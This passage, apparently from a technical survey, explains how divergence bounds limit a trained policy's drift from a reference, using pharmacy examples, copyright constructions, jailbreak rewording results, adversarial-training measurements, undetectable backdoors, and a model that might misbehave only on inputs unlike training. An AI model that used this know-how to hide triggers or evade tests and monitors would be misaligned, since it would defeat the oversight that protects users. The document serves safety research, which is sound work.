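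A budget of one in a million would make the harm tolerable for many purposes, but it would also limit how much the policy could help. The policy could hardly improve on its reference, so there would be no point in training it.

KL has the largest advantage when the reference's probability of harm is exactly zero. If the trusted pharmacist gives a lethal dose once in a million prescriptions, a budget of 0.105 nats allows lethal doses up to about 1.2% of the time, roughly what the total variation budget allowed. A stronger guarantee for rare but possible events requires a measure that depends on more than the average log ratio.

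### Near access-freeness

Copyright provides a worked case of such a measure. A generative model may reproduce protected text or images from its training data, and its developer would like to limit the probability of this. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compared the model with one that had never seen the protected work. For each protected work C, they assume a model safe_C that was trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

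Δ(p(·|x) || safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k,

where Δ is a divergence. Their two default choices are max-divergence and KL, with logarithms to base 2, so k is in bits. One bit is 0.69 nats.

With max-divergence, the event bound is

p(copies C | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(copies C | x).

The safe model can still produce something close to C by coincidence, but this is extremely unlikely for a long text. If it must match 200 tokens in a row, each with probability one quarter, it does so with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. A model within 20 bits of it copies the passage with probability at most 2⁻³⁸⁰. The reference needs to be benign for only one event at a time, so safe_C may well copy other works, for which different models serve as references.

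Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. For any C, the model whose half lacks C serves as safe_C. On each prompt, the final model gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Their total before rescaling is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so rescaling multiplies each probability by 1/(1 − TV). The final model therefore gives any output at most 1/(1 − TV) times the probability that either model gives it, which puts it within log₂[1/(1 − TV)] bits of both.

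In the simplest example, the first model reproduces one protected work half of the time, the second reproduces a different one half of the time, and otherwise they behave alike. The distance between them is 0.5. Neither model produces the other's memorised work, so the smaller of their two probabilities is zero for both works, and the final model copies neither. The final model gives every ordinary output twice the probability that the original models do, so it is exactly 1 bit from each of them.

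The same construction shows how the measures differ. Suppose the two models are 0.01 apart in total variation distance, and that the whole 1% consists of verbatim copying. The final model is about 0.01 from either of them, so it is nearly as good, but its probability of copying is tiny. Vyas and colleagues note that a 1% loss of performance may be tolerable where a 1% rate of infringement is not. Total variation distance is therefore a poor measure of infringement risk, though it is a sensible one for performance.

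This kind of guarantee is weak when k is large, and k can depend on the prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) constructed a training method for which the two-halves procedure fails completely. The method stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect, and returns the work when a user types the description. The model trained on the half that contains the work outputs it with probability 1. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is therefore zero for every output except the work, where it is tiny, and rescaling raises the work's probability to 1. The theorem still holds, because the two models are almost at distance 1 and the permitted k is enormous, but the user receives a verbatim copy. Cohen also proved that even a small, fixed k does not prevent someone from extracting the data over many prompts.

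The safe model can fail as well. If the prompt contains the protected text and asks the model to print it, safe_C will print it too, so a model that does the same still satisfies the definition. Vyas and colleagues consider this the right result and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. But someone trying to prevent poisonings would not be satisfied with a reference pharmacist who gave a lethal dose to anyone who specifically asked for one.

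A second difference from copyright is that the unsafe event can be very short. An accidental copy of a long passage may have a safety margin of hundreds of bits, but a harmful action may be a single word, such as "yes" in reply to a request for approval. If the reference policy wrongly outputs "yes" once in a million times, its margin is just under 20 bits, and a budget of 20 bits removes all protection.

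With KL instead of max-divergence, Vyas and colleagues need an extra assumption to get a similar bound. Suppose the log ratio stays within a factor of 1 ± η of its average, except with probability δ. Then

p(event) ≤ 2^((1+η)k) × safe_C(event) + δ.

This follows from splitting the event into two sets of outputs. The max-divergence argument covers those with a moderate ratio, and those with an extreme ratio have a total probability of at most δ. The assumption fails in the 9.5% case in the table, where the log ratio is 11.5 nats on the harmful outputs and slightly negative on all the others, so δ accounts for almost all of the risk.

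*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses KL as its main measure for a practical system. At each token, the system combines a strong model that may have memorised protected text with a weaker one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and keeps the KL divergence from the weaker model within a budget. On passages from 16 novels, with six pairs of models, the paper's methods removed up to 75% of the difference in measured copying between the strong model and the weak one, while the text stayed nearly as fluent and factual as the strong model's. The evidence that the system rarely copies comes mainly from these tests, because the formal guarantee is much weaker. For the 200-token passage above, a total KL budget of 10 nats by itself would allow copying about 3.7% of the time, whereas a max-divergence budget of 10 nats would keep the probability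 of copying below 2⁻³⁸⁵.

### Chi-squared penalties against over-optimisation

Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL but less strict than max-divergence, and it has a particular connection with errors in a learned reward. Developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements of outputs from the reference policy, so the model is fairly accurate on those outputs but may be badly wrong on others. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, so that its score improves while its true quality declines.

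Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on output y, and s² its mean square under the reference. The average error under the learned policy is then at most

Σ P(y)|e(y)| = Σ Q(y) [P(y)/Q(y)] |e(y)| ≤ √[(1 + χ²) s²],

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So chi-squared divergence directly limits how much worse the reward model can become as the policy moves away from the reference. The event bound is a special case: if the "error" is 1 on harmful outputs and 0 elsewhere, the formula becomes p ≤ √[(1 + χ²) q], the source of the 0.0016 above. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of ½ in their definition of chi-squared, so their values are half of those here.)

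The penalties also produce different policies. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and R, an output can become up to exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, the limit is about 11 instead of 22,026.

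They illustrate the effect with four possible actions and n training examples. Half of the time, the reference takes a decent action worth ½. It takes each of two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless fourth action the rest of the time. There is a good chance that neither rare action appears in the training data, in which case the reward model may confuse them. No method can then be expected to find the best action, but a sensible method should at least settle on the decent action.

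Suppose n = 1,000 and the reward model has confused the rare actions. With β = 0.072, the KL-penalised policy takes the bad rare action 50% of the time, although the reference takes it once in 2,000. With the mixed penalty at the same β, the policy takes the bad rare action 0.4% of the time and the decent action 99% of the time.

Comparing the two penalties at the same β makes the mixed penalty look better than it is, since a developer could strengthen the KL penalty. If β is doubled to about 0.145, the policy takes the bad action 3% of the time. But it then takes the decent action only 94% of the time, and no other β raises that figure, because a weaker penalty favours the rare bad action and a stronger one preserves too much of the reference's worthless action. The mixed penalty therefore has a real advantage in this example, but a much smaller one than the difference between 50% and 0.4%.

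Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With their method, the number of examples needed to match a given policy depends on how well the reference covers that policy, whereas with the usual KL-based methods it can depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. The proof assumes that the class of models contains the ideal regularised policy, that the rewards implied by the models are bounded, and that human preferences follow a standard statistical model (Bradley–Terry). The guarantee applies only to average reward, which a rare catastrophe might barely change, so an analyst still needs the event bound for unsafe events.

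### What the stricter measures cost

The same limits apply to useful outputs. Suppose a reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. With a bound of 1 nat, a learned policy can solve it at most 22% of the time under KL(learned||reference), 4.2% under order-2 Rényi divergence, and 0.27% under max-divergence. For the same number of nats, a stricter measure can therefore make the learned policy much less useful.

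But a developer can set a different budget for each measure. To solve the problem every time, the policy needs ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats under all three measures. At that budget, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to 55% under KL, 3.2% under order-2 Rényi divergence and 0.1% under max-divergence. If the useful behaviour is a thousand times as common in the reference as the harmful one, max-divergence limits the harmful behaviour most while still allowing the useful one, and on this problem it doesn't need a larger budget than the other measures.

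Order-2 Rényi divergence and max-divergence require a larger bound than KL when a policy should do something very unusual only occasionally. For example, a learned policy might copy its reference 90% of the time and otherwise give a brilliant answer that the reference gives once in a million attempts. Allowing this requires a bound of 1.06 nats under KL, 9.2 under order-2 Rényi divergence and 11.5 under max-divergence. Someone who wants a model to have occasional original ideas may value the room KL leaves for rare departures, but it also leaves room for occasional disasters.

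Increasing a KL budget also brings diminishing returns. Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in reward over the reference grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence, provided that high rewards are about as rare under the reference as they would be under a normal distribution. Increasing the budget from 1 nat to 10 raises the upper limit on the gain by a factor of about 3.2, while the permitted harm in the table rises from 9.5% to 76%.

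The drawback of chi-squared is that it biases the policy towards what the reference already does. In Huang and colleagues' guarantee, the penalty adds a loss of up to β(1 + χ²) when the learned policy is compared with any target policy, where χ² is measured between the target and the reference. If the target always takes a particular action, 1 + χ² is 2 when the reference takes that action half of the time, and 2,000 when the reference takes it once in 2,000 times. Even if the rare action is the best one, a penalty strong enough to guard against errors will usually prevent the policy from adopting it.

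Enforcing max-divergence can also require more draws and change the model's output distribution. Vyas and colleagues describe a simple filter that draws outputs from an unrestricted model until one has a log ratio of at most k to every safe model. If a fraction ν of draws pass, the filtered model is within k + log₂(1/ν) bits of the safe models. The filter needs 1/ν draws on average, and its total variation distance from the unrestricted model is up to 1 − ν. Setting k at the median log ratio makes ν one half, which adds only 1 bit to the bound and doubles the number of draws, but the filter then rejects half of the unrestricted model's outputs. The filter checks each output as it is drawn, but confirming a max-divergence bound from samples alone is harder because the largest ratio may belong to an output not yet drawn.

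## Deciding which inputs the bound must cover

The event bounds so far apply to one input at a time. A learned policy's distance from the reference policy may be tiny on one input and large on another, so a developer must decide which inputs the bound should cover. Let d(x) be the distance on input x, and let D be a probability distribution over inputs. An average-case bound limits the average of d(x) over inputs drawn from D. A worst-case bound limits d(x) on every input. A developer can estimate an average from samples but can't check every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. Average-case bounds are therefore much easier to obtain, but d(x) can still be dangerously large on rare inputs when the average is small.

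### One input in a million

Suppose a learned policy matches its reference on every input except prescriptions with a particular misprint, which make up one input in a million. On those prescriptions, it always hands over a package that the reference hands over with probability one in a billion. The total variation distance is almost 1 on the misprint and 0 everywhere else, so it averages about 0.000001. KL(learned||reference) is ln 1,000,000,000 ≈ 20.7 nats on the misprint and averages about 0.00002 nats. If the package contains a lethal dose, every customer whose prescription has the misprint receives one, even though both averages are tiny.

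Choosing a stricter measure for each input doesn't necessarily help. Order-2 Rényi divergence and max-divergence are also 20.7 nats on the misprint, so their averages are just as small. Chi-squared divergence, which involves no logarithm, is about a billion on the misprint and averages about 1,000. That would be a clear warning, but only if the sample included the misprint. A test on 100,000 random prescriptions would miss it 90% of the time.

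As with the three pharmacies in the first section, the average distance does not show how the risk is spread across inputs. A policy that hands over the lethal package with probability one in a million on every prescription has almost the same average distance as in the misprint case, but a murderer would need about a million attempts with that policy and only one with the misprint.

### What an average establishes

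For a single input drawn from D, an average-case bound is a real guarantee. Averaging the event bound over inputs gives

P(unsafe event) ≤ average of Q(unsafe event) + ε,

where ε is the average total variation distance. In the example the limit is one in a million plus one in a billion, which is almost exactly the true rate.

An average KL divergence also works. Because the inputs follow the same distribution under both policies, the average KL equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over input-output pairs, so the two-bin calculation from the previous section applies to it. With q at one in a billion and κ at 0.0000207 nats, the overall probability of harm is at most about three in a million.

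A bound of ε on the average distance also limits how many inputs can have a large distance. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with d(x) ≥ t is at most ε/t, because those inputs alone contribute at least t times their share to the average. If ε is 0.000001, at most one input in 10,000 can have a distance of 0.01 or more, and at most one in a million can have a distance of 1. The misprint example nearly reaches the last limit, so nobody can improve the inequality without knowing more about the policy. To be sure that fewer than one input in a billion has a distance of 0.01 or more, a developer would need an average below 10⁻¹¹.

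### When the inputs change

D is usually the distribution that the developer trained or tested on, and the policy may later receive inputs from a different distribution D′. Suppose that D′ gives no input more than C times the probability that D gives it. Then

Σ D′(x) d(x) ≤ C Σ D(x) d(x) ≤ Cε.

If a new branch of the pharmacy receives each kind of prescription at most five times as often as the old one, the average distance there is at most five in a million. The same argument works for average KL and any other distance that is never negative.

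C is often enormous. If each token in a 200-token prompt is 10% more likely under D′ than under D, the whole prompt is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely. If D′ includes an input that never occurs under D, C is infinite. If someone submits the misprint every time, C is a million and the limit on the average distance is 1, which is also the true value.

When only some of the inputs are new, a more useful bound is that the average total variation distance under D′ is at most ε + TV(D, D′), which holds because total variation distance never exceeds 1. If 1% of prescriptions start to arrive in a foreign format and the rest don't change, the bound is 0.010001. KL divergence has no maximum, so it has no such bound. A developer can retrain on the new format only after noticing it.

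The ratio C also describes how much an attacker searches. An attacker who draws n random inputs from D and submits the worst one produces any given input at most n times as often as D does, so C is at most n. If the average distance is one in a million, a thousand random draws raise it to at most one in a thousand. An attacker with no other information would need about a million draws to find the misprint, but most attackers know something about where to look.

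Rewording a harmful request can be enough to make a language model fulfill it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, rewrote the harmful requests in a public test set, SORRY-Bench, in 20 styles, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and translations. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 23.2% of the requests in their original wording and 21.0% on average over the 20 styles, but 58.5% when they were phrased as appeals to logic. For a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three figures were 13.1%, 32.8% and 91.5%. The averages probably make the models look safer than they are, because they include ciphers that a model may have failed to decode. A user who wants a harmful answer can choose the wording, so the highest figure matters most, and an untested style might produce a higher one.

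### A penalty computed under a different prompt

A developer can put a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, before the user's message. This prompt is part of the model's input, so a bound computed with one system prompt does not apply to another. Latif and colleagues, for example, tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for reasoning, refuse more harmful requests. During training they used a system prompt, or guardrail, that told the model to refuse such requests and help with all others, so that it would produce enough safe responses to reward. They then tested the model in plain chat without the guardrail, because people who download an open model may not use one.

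One of their training methods was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a judge labels each response safe or unsafe, an average KL divergence of κ means the unsafe rate can change by at most √(κ/2). This follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and averaging over prompts, since the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average. But the training code computed the penalty only with the guardrail in place. Guarded and plain-chat inputs don't overlap, so C is infinite and the penalty gives no bound for plain chat.

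The paper also explains how the model could change in plain chat with almost no penalty. For a small change u in the model's weights, the KL divergence is approximately ½uᵀFu, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly changes in each direction affect the outputs on the training prompts. If a change barely affects those outputs, its penalty is close to zero, however much it affects the outputs in plain chat.

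The test used 200 harmful requests with eight responses to each, and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Two other methods used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Neither method used a KL penalty, but one of them, ESPG, pulled the weights back towards their starting values at every step.

| Model | Unsafe responses in plain chat | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Score on 200 maths problems |
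|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |

The unsafe rate under GRPO did not detectably change, so the experiment shows that a bound was missing, not that the policy drifted harmfully. The penalty can't be credited with this stability, because the logged KL still left room for a large change. It stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but responses averaged almost 800 tokens, so the total could be about 1.5 nats per response. By Pinsker's inequality, that would allow the unsafe rate to change by up to 87 percentage points.

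ESPG's pull towards the starting weights does not depend on the prompt. Its unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower than that of plain evolution strategies, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. But to turn a limit on the change in weights into a limit on the change in behaviour, one must know how fast the outputs can change with the weights, which Latif and colleagues did not estimate. They also ran each method only once, used the same judge for training and testing, and gave GRPO a different set of training prompts, so the table is weak evidence about which method is best.

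### How hard a bad input is to find

Christiano proposed measuring the security of a policy by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, rather than by how common such inputs are. He argued that if finding one is exponentially hard, nobody will encounter one in practice. For a policy that faces attackers, this measure is more suitable than an average because it accounts for their search for such inputs.

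It can also supply an event bound. Suppose that an attacker with a certain budget of time and computing power has at most probability δ of finding an input with a total variation distance above t. Then, whatever input this attacker submits,

P(unsafe event) ≤ q + t + δ,

where q is the largest probability that the reference gives to the unsafe event on any input. For an attacker who only draws n inputs at random from D, Markov's inequality gives δ ≤ nε/t. With ε at one in a million, t at 0.01 and 100 draws, δ is at most 1%. For a cleverer attacker there is no such formula, and δ has to come from experiments or from a mathematical argument about the difficulty of the search.

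Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for turning a policy into a more secure one. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of attacking the policy, because adding a fixed amount would be far too slow. An attack that takes 20 minutes at first would take about 41,000 years after 30 rounds of doubling, but just over ten hours if each round only added 20 minutes. The initial policy must already be fairly secure, since the method has little chance of working if random inputs often cause failures.

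Christiano proposed dividing each input among many copies of the agent so that no copy sees all of it. If an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase, for example, copies that each read one word may never encounter the phrase. An unreasonably convincing argument is harder to deal with, because some copy must eventually judge whether it is valid. The agent could review an abstract outline of its own reasoning, but Christiano noted that an argument might survive this review, a review of the review, and so on. Attacking the agent would then be no harder than finding that argument. He later wrote that the method can't work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible.

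Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this kind of difficulty in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They used a language model that continued short stories, and treated any continuation that introduced an injury as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, blocked continuations that it classified as injurious. For the adversarial training, contractors looked for injurious continuations that the classifier would miss, and the researchers added these to its training data. After a first round of handwritten examples, the researchers used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful attacks, then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

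| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Injurious continuations missed on ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The times, shown with 95% intervals, roughly doubled, while the miss rate on ordinary stories did not change. There were only two misses, so a test of this size could hardly have detected an improvement. The remaining failures seemed milder. One of the worst before training mentioned a character losing their only hand, and one of the worst afterwards implied that a character's father had died.

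The time needed to find a failure only doubled, to 26 minutes. Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the gains were mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the 26 minutes may overstate the difficulty for a skilled attacker.

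In the same interview, Ziegler said he wanted both measures because a model that intended to misbehave could do so only on inputs that clearly did not come from training, or at random but so rarely that testing would probably miss it. Searching for bad inputs addresses the first danger, and measuring the failure rate on ordinary inputs addresses the second.

The 2022 classifier was small by current standards, but newer models can still be attacked in minutes if a change of wording is enough. In Latif and colleagues' rewording test, the most effective style got VibeThinker-3B to fulfil 58.8% of harmful requests before ESPG training and 23.4% afterwards, though they caution that the two figures may come from different test settings. The list of styles was fixed in advance, so the test did not measure how long a determined person would need to find a wording that works.

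### Hidden triggers

Even a long and skilful search may fail if someone has hidden the bad inputs. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

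"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier without detection by black-box tests, in which the tester submits inputs and sees only the outputs. No efficient black-box test can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if the tester can query both. The average distance between the two models is therefore negligible, although the worst-case distance is 1. Someone with the backdoor's secret key can easily find a bad input, but for everyone else it is infeasible.

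For certain training methods, reading all the weights and training data does not help a tester detect a backdoor. This limits what a safety certificate can achieve, because a classifier that is robust on every input may be indistinguishable from one that has a bad input close to every ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues considered several defences that do not rely on detection. The trainer could prove that they followed an agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, but this is difficult if the bank also relies on the trainer's expertise. The bank could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive this. It could also add random noise to every application, but it would need to know how large a change the trigger makes.

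These theorems mean that no number of passed black-box tests can establish a worst-case bound for a model from an untrusted trainer. They are about deliberate sabotage and do not show that ordinary training produces such triggers.

A defender may have an easier task if they only need to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game:

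1. The attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives the trigger the opposite label but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

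For functions like these, which always give the same label to the same input, ε is a limit on the average total variation distance. The trigger must be chosen at random, because if attackers could choose it, the original and altered functions could play symmetrical roles and the defender could not tell them apart.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best achievable error rate is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the error rate is one in a thousand, up to a constant factor. If the VC dimension is a million for the same ε, the guarantee may be no better than guessing. To achieve the best rate, the defender uses random examples to learn what label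 the input should have, repeats this several times, and raises an alarm if the majority of the learned labels disagree with the function's own label.

A defender with realistic computing power can succeed whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, and in some cases where it is not. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so the positive results may not extend to them.

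Which inputs the bound must cover also depends on how the attacker plants the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of some training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can therefore learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results, which allow attackers to interfere with more than the labels. The defender must still realise that a trigger exists and collect examples of it.

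### Three routes to a worst-case bound

In 2018 Christiano described adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to prevent catastrophic failures on every input. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that any of them would guarantee this.

It is hard to know when to stop adversarial training. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth kind of failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would find 24 kinds, and searching a thousand times as long would find only ten more. The world is far more varied than any test, so some of the remaining failures would probably occur in use. He suggested helping the adversary, for example by letting it alter some of the model's internal computation instead of only the input. If no permitted alteration causes a catastrophe, no input with the same effect as one of those alterations can cause one. But an adversary with too much freedom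 can make any model fail. Shah agreed that extra information might allow an adversary to find every failure, but he thought it would be very hard to know that it had.

Verification means proving mathematically that no input causes bad behaviour. This requires a precise specification of bad behaviour, and Shah regarded that requirement as fatal to verification on its own. To meet this requirement, Christiano proposed using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification and verifying that a faster model agrees with it. This resembles a distance bound, where the specification is that the learned policy stays within t of the reference on every input. The reference must then also be trustworthy on every input.

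Shah accepted that this was possible in theory but expected it to take too much compute, because most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification. Christiano replied that if the trusted model is only somewhat slower than the model being verified, verification should need only somewhat more compute. Shah worried more that a worst-case guarantee might need many more queries than training did, and that this ratio would grow with the complexity of the environment. Christiano thought this depended on the property. If a property is easy to satisfy, so that some model close to any given model has it, while the task uses almost all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the compute required. Shah agreed that his objection did not always hold. For distance bounds, the question is then whether a useful policy can stay well within the bound on every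 input, which is most plausible when the reference is already good at the task.

Transparency means examining a model's internal workings to find the conditions under which it would fail. Shah thought this would add safety but not guarantee it, since nobody could be sure that the tools revealed every kind of failure in a form people could understand. He also suspected that Christiano's earlier argument about detecting malign failures assumed that models generalise poorly to new inputs. He accepted Christiano's clarification that it did not, but this does not answer his objection about the tools. Christiano also warned that repeatedly training away the failures people can see might leave only those they can't understand. He thought developers who were not very confident in their tools should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

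All three routes are meant to rule out bad inputs in advance. A developer who still has the reference policy can also filter each output by its log ratio, as Vyas and colleagues proposed for copyright. On the misprinted prescription, the learned policy is a billion times as likely as the reference to hand over the lethal package, so a limit of 10 nats on the log ratio would block that output even if no search had found the misprint. The filter also works for planted triggers if the attacker has not tampered with the reference. It requires running both models on every input, and it can't detect a failure that both models share.

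## Obtaining a bound from training

A developer who filters every output by its log ratio has to keep running the reference policy for as long as the learned policy is in use. It would take less computation to obtain the bound in advance from how the developer trains the policy. Several training methods supply a bound, but they limit different quantities, and most limit them only on average over the training inputs. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling give a bound that holds for every input, because they restrict how a policy selects among the reference's outputs.

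### Imitating a benign demonstrator

Suppose a developer records which package a benign pharmacist hands over for each prescription, and trains a model to predict her choices. The usual training objective is log loss, which is −ln P(y|x) when the model gives probability P(y|x) to the package y that she chose for prescription x. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave her choice a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave her choice 1%. The average loss over her choices on an input is

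H(Q) + KL(Q||P),

where Q is her policy and H(Q) = −Σ Q(y) ln Q(y) is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable her choices are. Training can't change her entropy, so any reduction in the average loss is an equal reduction in KL(demonstrator||learned), the weaker direction for safety.

The developer can't determine the divergence from the loss alone. An average loss of 0.4 nats could come from a perfect model of a pharmacist who varies her choices, or from a model that is 0.4 nats away from a pharmacist who never varies them. The developer therefore needs a separate argument that the learner's loss is close to the lowest possible.

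One such argument applies to a learner that averages N candidate policies, one of which is exactly the pharmacist's. The learner starts with equal weights and predicts with the weighted average. After each example, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to her actual choice, then rescales the weights. The learner's probability for a whole series of choices is the unweighted average of the N candidates' probabilities for that series, so it is at least 1/N of the probability under her own policy. The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds hers by at most ln N, and the expected sum of the KL divergences over the series is also at most ln N.

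With e¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates (about 10⁴³⁴) and a million examples, the average divergence is at most 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 nats. Since the pharmacist never gives a lethal dose, the learner's average probability of giving one is at most 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.001. The bound applies to the predictions the learner makes while learning, whatever prescriptions arrive, as long as someone keeps showing it the pharmacist's choices.

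A learner's regret is the gap between its total loss and that of the best candidate. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* contrasts an online guarantee, which bounds regret on any sequence of inputs, with a batch guarantee, which holds only for new inputs from the training distribution. Inputs that arrive after training usually come from a different distribution, so a batch guarantee seldom strictly applies to them. The essay also explains that prediction is an easy case because each example shows how well every candidate would have done, so regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A reinforcement learner may have to try a candidate to find out how good it is, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, which is far too much when there are e¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

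Without the assumption that the pharmacist's policy is among the candidates, a predictor could match the best candidate's total score and still fail on important decisions. In Arbital's example, a predictor is better than any human at forecasting some trivial detail. It gains a point each time it does so, and each point can offset a completely wrong prediction on an important decision. In the pharmacy, the detail might be which of two identical bags the pharmacist picks up. If the candidates give each bag 50% and the predictor is always right, it gains 0.69 nats per customer. After 30 customers it has gained 20.8 nats, which is enough to offset giving her correct choice of drug a probability of one in a billion on one prescription. If her true policy is among the candidates, no predictor can beat it on average, so a predictor can't expect to build up this surplus.

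Neural networks don't average e¹⁰⁰⁰ explicit candidates, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for the way developers train them. A deployed imitator's earlier mistakes also lead it into situations that the demonstrator's record may not contain.

### A bound on a distribution over policies

If the developer can recognise failures, a PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound can limit the average failure rate across a distribution of policies.

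The idea is easiest to see for a single policy. Before looking at any data, the developer gives each possible policy a prior weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. A policy that fails on a share p of inputs gets through n random tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). If p is above

[ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)]/n,

that probability is at most wδ. Summing over all policies, the probability that any of them passes every test while its failure rate is above its own limit is at most δ. The developer can therefore choose a policy after seeing the results, and the limit for that policy still holds.

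For a distribution over policies, KL(posterior||prior) takes the place of ln(1/w). The posterior is the distribution that training produces, and p is the failure rate averaged over policies drawn from it and over inputs. If there are no failures in n samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

−ln(1 − p) ≤ [KL(posterior||prior) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

With a million samples, a divergence of 1,000 nats and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is (1,000 + 12.2)/1,000,000, so the average failure rate is at most about 0.001. In the event bounds for single outputs, allowing a divergence of 13.8 nats was enough to remove all protection against a one-in-a-million harm. Here the bound is still useful at 1,000 nats because it divides the divergence by the number of samples.

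For a large network, the divergence can be far greater. If a model has a billion 16-bit parameters and the prior treats all settings as equally likely, a posterior that picks out one setting has a divergence of 11 billion nats, and a million samples give no useful bound. A common remedy is to add random noise to the trained weights. Suppose the prior and posterior are both normal distributions with standard deviation s for each weight, with the prior centred on the starting weights and the posterior on the trained weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2s², so a distance of 45s gives about 1,000 nats. The bound applies to the noisy policies, which must also pass the tests.

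The bound holds only if the inputs are independent draws from the distribution on which the policy will be used and the judge detects every failure. Even then, it limits only the average failure rate across policies, so it doesn't show whether a few policies fail often or all of them fail rarely.

### A penalty and a budget

In reinforcement learning the developer usually has the reference policy itself and can compute its probabilities. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe the objective at the core of most methods for aligning language models. On a prompt x, the developer looks for the policy P that maximises

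average of r(x, y) under P − β KL(P||Q),

where r is the reward, Q is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution, which the comparison with chi-squared penalties already used, is

P*(y|x) = Q(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute P* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(P||P*) for any policy P. The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is largest when P = P*.

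Training rarely finds the exact solution, but a weaker condition is enough for a bound. The reference policy pays no penalty, so its score is its own average reward. If the trained policy scores at least as well on the full objective, then

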